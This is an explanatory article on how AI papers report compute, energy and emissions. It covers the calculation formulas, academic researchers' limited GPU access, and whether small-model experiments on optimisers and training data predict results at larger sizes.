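# Energy and compute reporting in AI research papers: hardware limits, grid dependence and the case for efficiency measures

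## How the energy and emissions of an experiment are calculated

Energy and compute reporting means stating in an artificial intelligence (AI) research paper how much computation, electricity and greenhouse gas emissions the results involved. Most authors report only how accurate a method is. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (McGinness, Pagendam and Offner, 2026) used a language model to review all 5,285 main-track papers of NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's largest conferences. About 40% reported the computation they used in some form, and about 1% mentioned environmental impact. Many authors also cannot run the largest models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Such researchers test their ideas on small models and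 extrapolate to large ones. Readers often cannot judge how much computation and energy a result required or whether it would hold at a larger size. Under the proposal known as Green AI, authors would publish efficiency alongside accuracy. Whether they should depends partly on how well anyone can calculate the computation, energy and emissions involved. The calculation is short, but several of its inputs are hard to get.

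### The basic terms

An AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, together with the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Training sets the parameters, which usually start out random. The developer's program feeds data through the model, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this many times. Inference is running the finished model, as happens whenever a chatbot answers a question.

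Training and inference both come down to enormous numbers of simple arithmetic steps. One step, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. For inference with a language model, McGinness and colleagues recommend a rule of thumb: the FLOPs are about twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. A model with 12 billion parameters that handles 1,000 tokens therefore performs about 24 trillion operations. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only that part.)

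Because the steps are simple and many of them can run at the same time, they suit a chip built for parallel work, most commonly the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so eight GPUs running for 100 hours make 800 GPU-hours. The unit measures only time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The project's Nvidia H100 GPUs drew about 600 watts each, while the AMD processors that produced some of the training data drew about 200 watts per logical GPU on equivalent work. The two kinds of chip also differ in how much they can calculate in an hour, so the paper reports their GPU-hours separately.

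A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the amount of energy a device drawing 1,000 watts uses in one hour.

### The two formulas

Two multiplications lead from an experiment to its emissions. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a review of how researchers assess AI's carbon footprint, give them in essentially this form:

Energy (kWh) = number of GPUs × hours × average power per GPU (kW) × PUE

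Emissions (kg CO2-equivalent) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2-equivalent per kWh)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead add 20% to the electricity used by the computing equipment. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it varies by location and hour.

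An author knows the number of GPUs and the hours, or can read them from the job's log, but someone has to measure average power while the job runs. On Nvidia hardware, the standard command nvidia-smi gives the momentary draw of each GPU, and a script can record it at intervals. Morrison and colleagues took readings more than once a second. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* that power readings can rarely be retrieved months or years after training, so authors usually need to set up the recording beforehand.

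The other two terms, PUE and carbon intensity, cannot be measured during the run. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026), written for climate modellers, classes them as external factors that depend on the facility and its location. Morrison and colleagues got their values by asking the company that hosts their machines and the utility that supplies it. Authors without such contacts use averages, which differ considerably. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the mean PUE in 2024 was 1.145 for American facilities that serve AI equipment and 1.45 for all American data centres. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry-wide average of 1.52, although new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower.

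### A worked example, with measured and with rated power

Eight GPUs that run for 100 hours and draw an average of 300 watts each use 8 × 100 × 0.3 = 240 kWh. In a building with a PUE of 1.2, the run accounts for 240 × 1.2 = 288 kWh. At the carbon intensity of the Texas electricity used for Olmo 3, 0.332 kg of CO2-equivalent per kWh, it emits about 96 kg. The energy figure would be 275 kWh with Smith and colleagues' average PUE for AI facilities and 365 kWh with the Uptime Institute's average.

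If nobody recorded the power, the usual substitute is rated power, the maximum that the manufacturer specifies. For a single chip, authors generally use its thermal design power (TDP), the heat that its cooling system must be able to remove. Nvidia's A100, a common chip in the models of 2022 and 2023, is rated at 400 watts, so the estimate for the same run is 8 × 100 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 384 kWh, a third more than before. For the later H100, rated at 700 watts, the estimate is 672 kWh, more than double. An H100 can average 300 watts or less in practice. Some of those that trained Olmo 3 averaged between 130 and 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for other GPUs to finish.

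Hardware typically draws between 60% and 80% of its rated power, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source models. The paper therefore treats an estimate from rated power as an upper bound. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions for models on the sharing site Hugging Face, instead multiplies rated power by a utilisation factor. Morrison and colleagues note that Meta's reports on its Llama models assumed full rated power throughout training.

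A GPU's rated power gives an upper bound on the energy the GPU itself uses, but not on the energy the whole server uses. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In one run, they trained Llama2-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to answer questions about images, which took eight hours and used 62 kWh. An estimate based on the manufacturer's rating for the server, 10.2 kW, would have been about 82 kWh, roughly a third too high. An estimate based on the combined ratings of the eight GPUs, 5.6 kW, would have been 45 kWh, more than a quarter too low, because the server's other parts also draw power. If a paper says only that it used rated power, readers cannot tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

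The error from using a server's rated power also depends on the workload. Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet, on the same server in batches of 512 images, which kept the GPUs only 36% busy. The server typically drew 4.68 kW and the run used 123 kWh, less than half the estimate based on its rated power. Lower power draw does not necessarily mean lower energy use, however. With batches of 4,096 images, the draw rose to 6.26 kW, but the run used only 30 kWh because training took about 5 hours instead of nearly 27.

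Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with published benchmark runs on up to 64 servers. Even the heaviest workloads averaged no more than 76% of the server's rated power. Estimates based on rated power differed from the measured draw by 27 to 37% on average, while a statistical model that accounted for the number of operations per server and the type of AI model differed by about 11%. Rated power can therefore be corrected reasonably well without a meter, at least for this one kind of server.

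Researchers who use a closed model, which is available only through its owner's service, don't know the GPU-hours or power draw. They do know the token count, because the owner bills by the token. McGinness and colleagues suggest starting from the FLOP rule above and converting operations to energy with the chip maker's published figures. The weak point is the number of parameters, which owners of closed models almost never publish. As a stopgap, they assume 50 billion active parameters, about the number in an open model with similar test scores, and claim only that the result is the right order of magnitude.

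### The system boundary

The 288 kWh of the example covers eight GPUs and the building's overhead on those GPUs. It covers nothing else. The list of what a figure counts and what it omits is its system boundary, and two authors who draw the boundary differently can publish very different figures for the same experiment without either making a mistake. An author may leave out:

- Processors other than the GPU, along with memory, storage and network equipment.
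- Idle machines. The Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW while doing nothing, so 100 idle hours between experiments would add 186 kWh, not far short of what the example's GPUs use in their 100 hours of work.
- Cooling and power conversion, which drop out if the author omits PUE.
- Failed runs, and the trials and tuning that come before the final run. For Olmo 3 this development work took 82% of the GPU-hours, leaving aside the generation of training data.
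- Hardware manufacture. Morrison and colleagues put it at 0.013 kg of CO2-equivalent per GPU-hour, spread over a four-year life. That would add about 10 kg to the example's 96 kg, but GPU makers do not disclose the data and the estimate is rough.

If an author measures only the GPUs, the total omits the energy used by the rest of the server, even after multiplying by PUE. This is easy to overlook, but PUE only adds the energy that the building uses beyond its computing equipment. In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) measured how much is left out. They trained BERT, an early language model, for 12 hours on one GPU and recorded the power draw of each component. The GPU drew 187.1 of 251.6 watts, or 74%, and the two central processors and the memory drew the rest. They counted only GPUs in their main experiments, partly because cloud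 customers often share the other components and their electricity use is hard to divide, and they warned that their totals were underestimates.

That measurement is dated, comes from a single consumer-grade card in an ordinary server, and leaves out fans, disks and network equipment. For a current AI data centre at full load, the research group Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, that switches and other computing equipment multiply this by 1.14, and that the building multiplies it by a further 1.4. Total power is therefore 2.44 times that of the GPUs, which account for about 41% of it. Morrison and colleagues used the first two factors, 1.74 together, with their own PUE of 1.2. For the worked example, their method gives 240 × 1.74 × 1.2, or about 501 kWh, compared with 288 kWh in the GPU-only version. The factor of 1.74 is uncertain, since Epoch AI derived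 it from the specifications of one newer Nvidia system. Epoch AI used 1.82 in an earlier estimate, based on the specifications of an H100 server, and the ratio in the BERT run was 1.34. Across that range, the result for the example varies from 387 to 524 kWh.

The result depends largely on where the energy is measured. Kim and colleagues describe four options: software that reads the sensors inside a GPU or central processor, a controller that reports on a whole server, a power strip that feeds a rack, and the building's main meter. Readings taken further from the chip miss less, but they also include energy used by other people's work, so the author has to decide how much of the total belongs to the experiment.

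Google's figure for the energy used by an AI prompt depends on what is counted. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports three figures for the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025. The AI chips alone used 0.10 watt-hours in the most efficient tenth of data centres and 0.14 in average ones. Including central processors, memory, idle machines held in reserve and the building's overhead raises the figure to 0.24, of which the chips account for 58%. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put an average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not say what that included, so nobody outside the company can tell which of Google's figures is comparable.

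## Surveys of researchers: what hardware they have and what it can run

The leading open-weight models of late 2026 need dozens of GPUs, while a typical academic AI researcher can use about four. The GPUs need enough memory to hold the model, and even a model that fits may take months to train. More hardware would not give researchers access to the parameters of closed models, which their owners do not release. The memory a model needs is simple to calculate, but the evidence on what hardware researchers have comes mostly from two surveys, from 2021 and 2024.

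### How much memory a model needs

Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore occupies 140 GB. An A100 or H100 GPU has up to 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two.

Training takes about eight times as much memory. With Adam, the most common algorithm for adjusting the parameters, the GPUs typically hold 16 bytes for every parameter:

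- 2 bytes for the parameter itself.
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which tells the program which way to adjust the parameter and how strongly.
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, because many adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits.
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of past gradients and one of their squares.

For 70 billion parameters, this comes to 1,120 GB, which exactly fills 14 GPUs of 80 GB. A real run needs more because the GPUs must also store activations, the intermediate results used to compute the gradients.

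The best open-weight models are far larger than 70 billion parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest among all open-weight models, and Amazon Ergo scored highest among American open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Ergo has 1.1 trillion. When Moonshot announced the previous version, Kimi K3, in July 2026, the largest open-weight model was DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Two years earlier, Meta's flagship Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and could fit on 11 GPUs.

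Small open-weight models also continue to appear. Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution*, a list of open-weight models grouped by design, includes models as small as 350 million parameters. Google's Gemma 4 31B, also on the list, fits on one 80 GB GPU.

The table applies the same arithmetic to several sizes. The number of 80 GB GPUs is in brackets, and no figure includes activations or other working memory.

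| Model | Parameters | To hold at 16 bits | To hold at 4 bits | To train with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB (1) | 16 GB (1) | 496 GB (7) |
| Example above | 70 billion | 140 GB (2) | 35 GB (1) | 1,120 GB (14) |
| Round figure | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB (25) | 500 GB (7) | 16,000 GB (200) |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB (28) | 550 GB (7) | 17,600 GB (220) |
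| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB (70) | 1,400 GB (18) | 44,800 GB (560) |

According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, called the active parameters, for any given token. This cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of about 27 but does not reduce the memory needed, because the next token may require different parameters.

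Storing the parameters at lower precision reduces the memory a model needs. At 4 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fits on a single 48 GB workstation card. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was a 1.03 TB download. Its successor, K2 Thinking, is 594 GB, which Willison attributes to 4-bit storage. Rounding can make a model less accurate, although Moonshot describes this change as lossless. Lower-precision storage helps much less with training, where the precise copy of the parameters and Adam's averages take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter.

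Researchers can also rent GPUs from a cloud company, which gives them complete control of the model, but they pay for every GPU it occupies. If they pay a provider to run the model instead, they need no GPUs. Willison quotes an estimate by Artificial Analysis that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in its tests. A provider's service is enough for studying a model's answers, but researchers can't use it to examine or change the parameters, or to measure the electricity, because the machines belong to the provider.

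### Access to the parameters

The strongest models are available only as a paid service. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are neither. Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days. A laboratory that needs the parameters can therefore use models about three months behind the best models available to the public, if it has the 18 to 70 GPUs that Kimi requires. With a single GPU, it is limited to much smaller models.

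Downloadable parameters do not show how much compute or energy a model's training used. Moonshot has not disclosed how many GPUs or GPU-hours the main training of Kimi K3 took, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information required by the standard definition of open source. Outsiders can measure the energy these models use when they run, but they cannot repeat the training to measure how much energy it used.

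### What researchers said they had

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers over three weeks in April 2024. They spread the questionnaire by word of mouth, on Twitter and through Slack channels shared between universities. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. Allen and Taufer cite this survey. Respondents typically had four GPUs for days at a time, while the better equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days.

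The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090, a desktop card with 24 GB of memory, the 48 GB A6000 and the 80 GB A100. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, then the newest generation. The 70-billion-parameter example can run at 16 bits on four A100s, which have 320 GB in total, but not on four RTX 3090s, which have 96 GB.

A larger cluster does not always allow larger experiments. In the same survey, 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several servers, so the largest model they could train had to fit on one server. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs. Access to hardware varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, while a Swiss researcher was expecting a shared national system with 10,000 H100s.

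Renting GPUs could fill such gaps, but most respondents had no budget for it, and Khandelwal and colleagues think the reason is price. A university could buy a server with eight A100s for less than $200,000, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (2025) likewise describes commercial cloud computing as too expensive for leading-edge research but attractive for large, short jobs.

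Between 70% and 80% of respondents used their GPUs for running models, training small ones, or fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset). Only 17%, or eight or nine people, reported using them to pre-train models with fewer than a billion parameters. Pre-training is the initial training on a large general dataset. Even if Khandelwal and colleagues had drawn the 50 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 17% figure would be about ten percentage points.

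In the older and larger survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), Lee, Puerto and colleagues collected 312 responses in July 2021. They wrote to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on natural language processing (NLP), and advertised on Twitter. Unlike Khandelwal and colleagues, they included people in industry, who made up about a quarter of the sample. Of the 229 respondents who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Together, 87.8% of the 229 had only 9.7% of the GPUs, an average of between five and six each, while the 15 people with more than 100 each had 85.6%.

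Because of the shortage, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that was important for one of their projects in the previous year. About a third often or always lacked the resources to reproduce earlier results, and students had significantly more trouble with this than researchers at large companies. Reviewers had asked 30.1% of respondents for additional experiments that they did not have the resources to run.

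Both surveys relied on volunteers, and people who are short of GPUs have more reason than others to answer questions about a shortage. Lee and colleagues say their survey is not representative. They received no replies from Africa, for example. The figure for concentration depends heavily on the best-equipped respondent, who reported 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of the total of about 11,200. Without that reply, the share of the bottom 87.8% would have been about 13%. The total may also include some GPUs more than once, since colleagues who share a cluster could each have reported it.

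The surveys are still good evidence that shortages at many institutions prevent particular kinds of work. They do not show what fraction of the field is affected, and their age makes them a weaker guide to current shortages. Some universities have certainly bought hardware since 2024, but the memory needed to hold the largest open-weight flagship model has grown about sevenfold since Llama 3.1.

### Evidence from models and papers

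Published work provides evidence of the gap that does not depend on who answers a questionnaire. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) used the term "compute divide" for the gap between large technology firms and less prestigious universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) traced its growth in data on about 650 notable models, meaning models that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. Among the quarter of models that used the most computation for their period, the share from academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers produced 81% of these models. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of all notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI could not identify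 any from academia that year.

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware described in papers from NeurIPS 2021. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did, on average, and around 30% of them had better hardware than any academic team. This comparison is less reliable than the one based on notable models. A caption gives the sample as 2,333 papers, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, of which only 109 had enough information to estimate training compute.

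Lee and colleagues surveyed researchers in the same year and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found no significant difference in the number of GPUs available between any academic group and any industry group. Researchers at large companies did report more, but most of the difference came from a few people with exceptional resources. A few such people can greatly raise an average, which may explain the much larger, five-fold gap at NeurIPS. Lee and colleagues also counted GPUs without asking how powerful they were. Together, the two results suggest that a typical industry researcher may not be much better equipped than one at a university, but that almost all the very large clusters are in industry.

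### Training time and software settings

Four A100s have enough memory to train a model of up to 20 billion parameters with Adam, not counting activations, but training time limits them to much smaller models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long pre-training takes on academic hardware by testing well-known models on up to eight GPUs. They found the largest batch that would fit in memory, timed a few training steps and multiplied the average time per step by the number of steps in the original training. The study took about 2,000 GPU-hours, far less than training all the models would have.

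They first used default software settings and then looked for faster ones. Three changes have no real cost to the user: compiling the model's code for the GPU, substituting hand-optimised versions of common operations, and dropping some unneeded precision in multiplications. Three others save memory but can slow training down:

- Activation checkpointing: the program discards some activations and computes them again when it needs them.
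- Sharding: each GPU holds a part of the parameters, gradients and Adam's averages, not a full copy.
- Offloading: the program moves some of these numbers to the server's main memory.

Memory-saving methods can speed up training overall by making room for larger batches, but a poor combination of them slows it down. The best of up to 22 combinations was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median and 4.7 times as fast as the worst, and the median was slower than using none of the methods. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore recommend testing every combination, which takes a few hours for each pairing of model and GPU.

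Training was 4.3 times as fast on average with the best settings as with the defaults, counting only models that the defaults could train. The table shows how many days four A100s take to train some of the Pythia models, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released for scientific study.

| Parameters | Default settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 days | 3 days |
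| 1 billion | 41 days | 18 days |
| 2.8 billion | Does not fit | 71 days |
| 6.9 billion | Does not fit | 170 days |

The 2.8-billion-parameter model needs 45 GB by the 16-byte rule, but with default settings it did not fit on GPUs with 80 GB, presumably because activations and other overhead took up the rest. The rule gives a minimum, and actual memory use is often well above it.

EleutherAI originally trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Training it on four A100s takes 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Newer hardware accounts for part of that saving, but the drop from 41 days to 18 is due to software alone, and the new settings don't change the training recipe. Two authors who train the same model on the same GPUs could therefore report GPU-hours that differ by a factor of two or more. Their energy figures would probably differ by less, because a busier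 GPU draws more power.

The 18-day estimate covers one uninterrupted run, with no crashes and no trial runs beforehand, so a research project would take longer. Newer models also train on more data. OLMo-1B, a model of similar size from 2024, used ten times as many tokens as Pythia, which would extend the 18 days to about six months. More expensive hardware shortens training. Khandelwal and colleagues compared four H100s, which cost about $130,000 and could train the Pythia model in 8 days, with two RTX 3090s, which cost about $4,000 and needed 108 days.

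### Public computing programmes

Governments have responded to the shortage with shared computers. The largest recent American effort, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models from government agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, counts more than 25 private-sector partners and over 800 research projects. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent.

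In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award pays for a national portal, user support, training and coordination (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). It does not buy a large new cluster, so the computing available will depend on what the partners contribute. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, which is modest for a national programme.

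Shared computers do not always reach the researchers who have the least hardware. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the US, made up about 71% of the users of NSF's national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Researchers elsewhere may lack support staff, training or the habit of using such systems. To help reach them, the University of Memphis set up a regional cluster in 2024 with NSF money. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) describes small grants for new projects there and the difficulty of teaching students who have never used a large computer.

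One of Khandelwal's respondents was waiting for a Swiss system that shows what a bigger public investment can do. A Swiss public consortium has since trained a national language model on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla reports, released the parameters, data and training code. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 229 first authors, also recommends shared and affordable computing.

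### Research that needs little hardware

Plenty of good research does not need large models. Allen and Taufer point out that theory and small-team software development have modest computing requirements, and that academics have often responded to hardware shortages with ideas that others later scaled up. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the compute divide partly to the greater diversity of academic research, since some academics study questions that require less computation. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 36.2% of respondents had not lacked the resources for any important experiment in the previous year, and 31.4% thought more resources would rarely or never have made the community value their work more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) makes a related case from NLP papers.

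Small laboratories can do more when they start from released models. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which one desktop GPU took about seven minutes to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, to 85% accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Training RoBERTa originally took about 1,000 GPUs running for a day. After Google released BERT in 2018, academics and others developed a line of research on how it works, and by 2021 about 3% of NeurIPS papers studied BERT or one of its variants. More than half of Khandelwal's respondents used their GPUs to analyse models.

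This kind of research depends on companies continuing to release parameters, and it usually cannot show why a training method works, because that requires training several models that differ in one respect. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text. Researchers initially credited its success to its training objective, which rewards the model for distinguishing matching pairs of images and captions from mismatched ones. More than two years after CLIP's release, controlled experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit. A laboratory with four GPUs could run such a comparison on small models in weeks, though the result might not hold for large ones.

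## Experiments across model sizes: when small-scale results mislead

Limited hardware restricts a laboratory to small models, whose results may not hold for large ones. It also leaves time for only a few training runs, so researchers may prefer a method only because it is easier to tune. Repeating a comparison at several sizes shows whether the result depends on size, and running more tuning trials at one size shows whether it depends on tuning. Researchers can easily confuse the two problems, and some disputes about model size have turned out to be partly about tuning.

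### Optimisers

Most developers train their models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. Many papers propose other optimisers and report that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. A true twofold speed-up would roughly halve the electricity used in a training run, but much of the evidence comes from small models.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared the optimizer AdamW with ten alternatives on language models of 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters, and tested the leading ones on models of up to 1.2 billion. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, then on two, four and eight times as many. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts unseen text, and estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. An optimizer has a speed-up of 1.4 if AdamW needs 1.4 times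 as many tokens to match it.

No alternative optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The largest speedup was at 130 million parameters, and it fell to about 1.3 at the next two sizes and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, models trained with Muon, one of the best alternatives, did no better on benchmarks than models trained with AdamW (an average of 66.98% against 67.15%). Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 runs and used it to predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

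Part of the speedup claimed earlier for new optimisers came from comparing them with poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. That is as large a gain as the one claimed for many of the new optimisers.

Tuning may also explain the decline with size. Wen and colleagues searched for the best hyperparameters for models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion, they extrapolated most of them from the smaller models and ran a full search only for AdamW, with the smallest amount of data. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted the learning rate with model size using a theory called maximal update parameterisation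 (μP). They also reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small, in proportion to the model's width. Muon and two other alternatives then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when both settings were left unchanged. Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers used a scaling rule that suits AdamW.

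Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a small difference in loss can represent a large difference in computation. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computation needed to reach it. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a 1.4-fold speed-up.

Qiu and colleagues make a good case that poor hyperparameters could produce the decline that Wen and colleagues found, but they do not prove that this happened. Wen and colleagues saw part of the decline at sizes they had tuned directly. They also used larger batches, so their models processed more tokens between weight updates. Neither team trained a model larger than 1.4 billion parameters. Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method works at that size but not how much computation it saves.

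Hardware can also affect a comparison through the batch size. Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that an optimiser called Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite and attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, which suit a machine with one to eight GPUs. Wen and colleagues needed batches of at least 400,000 tokens to keep 128 Google chips busy, a cluster about as powerful as 12 H100s. Small batches give noisier estimates of how to adjust the parameters, and Mars averages out some of that noise. A laboratory with one server and a laboratory with a small cluster could therefore correctly choose different optimisers for their own hardware.

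### Training data

Developers also use small models to choose training data, since training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would cost too much. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this works. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections. They used three random seeds, which determine the initial parameters and the order of the data, for each combination of size and collection, giving 1,050 models in total. For all sizes below the largest, they stopped the second and third runs early.

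The 25 collections form 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did in about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model of that size takes only about 2% of the computation of the large one, so the small test is efficient, but it still picks the wrong collection in about 60 of the 300 pairs.

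Some of those errors are probably near-ties, where the wrong choice makes little difference. For some collections, repeated runs of the 1-billion-parameter model on the same data had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the benchmark. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less computation than the large model used. Their predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly better than guessing.

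A finer score can help when a small model fails almost every programming problem. The model's accuracy is then close to zero whatever the training data, but the probability it assigns to the correct solution still varies with the data. Ranking training collections by that probability raised the share of correct choices on two programming benchmarks from about chance to 80%, but brought no similar improvement on two mathematics benchmarks.

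In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise *DataDecide* for using the same hyperparameters for every collection. In practice, a developer tunes the large model for the collection it has chosen, and the best settings differ between collections. In one of their tests, a small increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of a popular collection and a version of it with more repetitive text removed.

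Wang and colleagues make small-scale rankings of datasets more reliable by training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The effect of one training step on the loss has a part proportional to the learning rate and a part proportional to its square. The proportional part reflects how closely the training data match the test data, and it ranks datasets in much the same order in small and large models. The squared part can change that order, but it almost vanishes at a very low learning rate. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets using three kinds of small model and compared the results with those from a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean an identical order, was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 for all three at low rates. The project took more than 20,000 training runs, none of them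 on a model larger than 1 billion parameters, and it did not cover training that repeats the data.

The ranking of two repetition counts, the number of times a model trains on the same text, can reverse over a narrow range of model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) covers training with too little text. A model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 passes through a set of Wikipedia-derived text than after 24, but with 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 lower after 24 passes. That gap is large compared with the 0.003 improvement that Wen and colleagues counted as worth keeping when they tuned their optimisers. A larger model presumably memorises repeated text sooner.

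Other data choices have worked across much larger differences in model size. *αTransfer* (2026) cites DoReMi, a method that uses a 280-million-parameter model to set the proportions of different kinds of text for an 8-billion-parameter model. *ProMix* (2026) does something similar for robot control, where a search on a 15-million-parameter model took 11 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for a search at 7 billion parameters. The proportions from the small search beat equal proportions by 7.3% to 11.4% at all the sizes tested, including 7 billion. But equal proportions are an easy baseline, so the small search may have missed the best mixture for the large model.

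### Fitting a curve through several sizes

A test at one small size rests on the assumption that the winner there also wins at the larger size. It cannot detect a method that starts behind and improves faster. With results at several sizes, researchers can estimate each method's rate of improvement by fitting a scaling law, for example:

L(C) = L∞ + α × C^(−γ)

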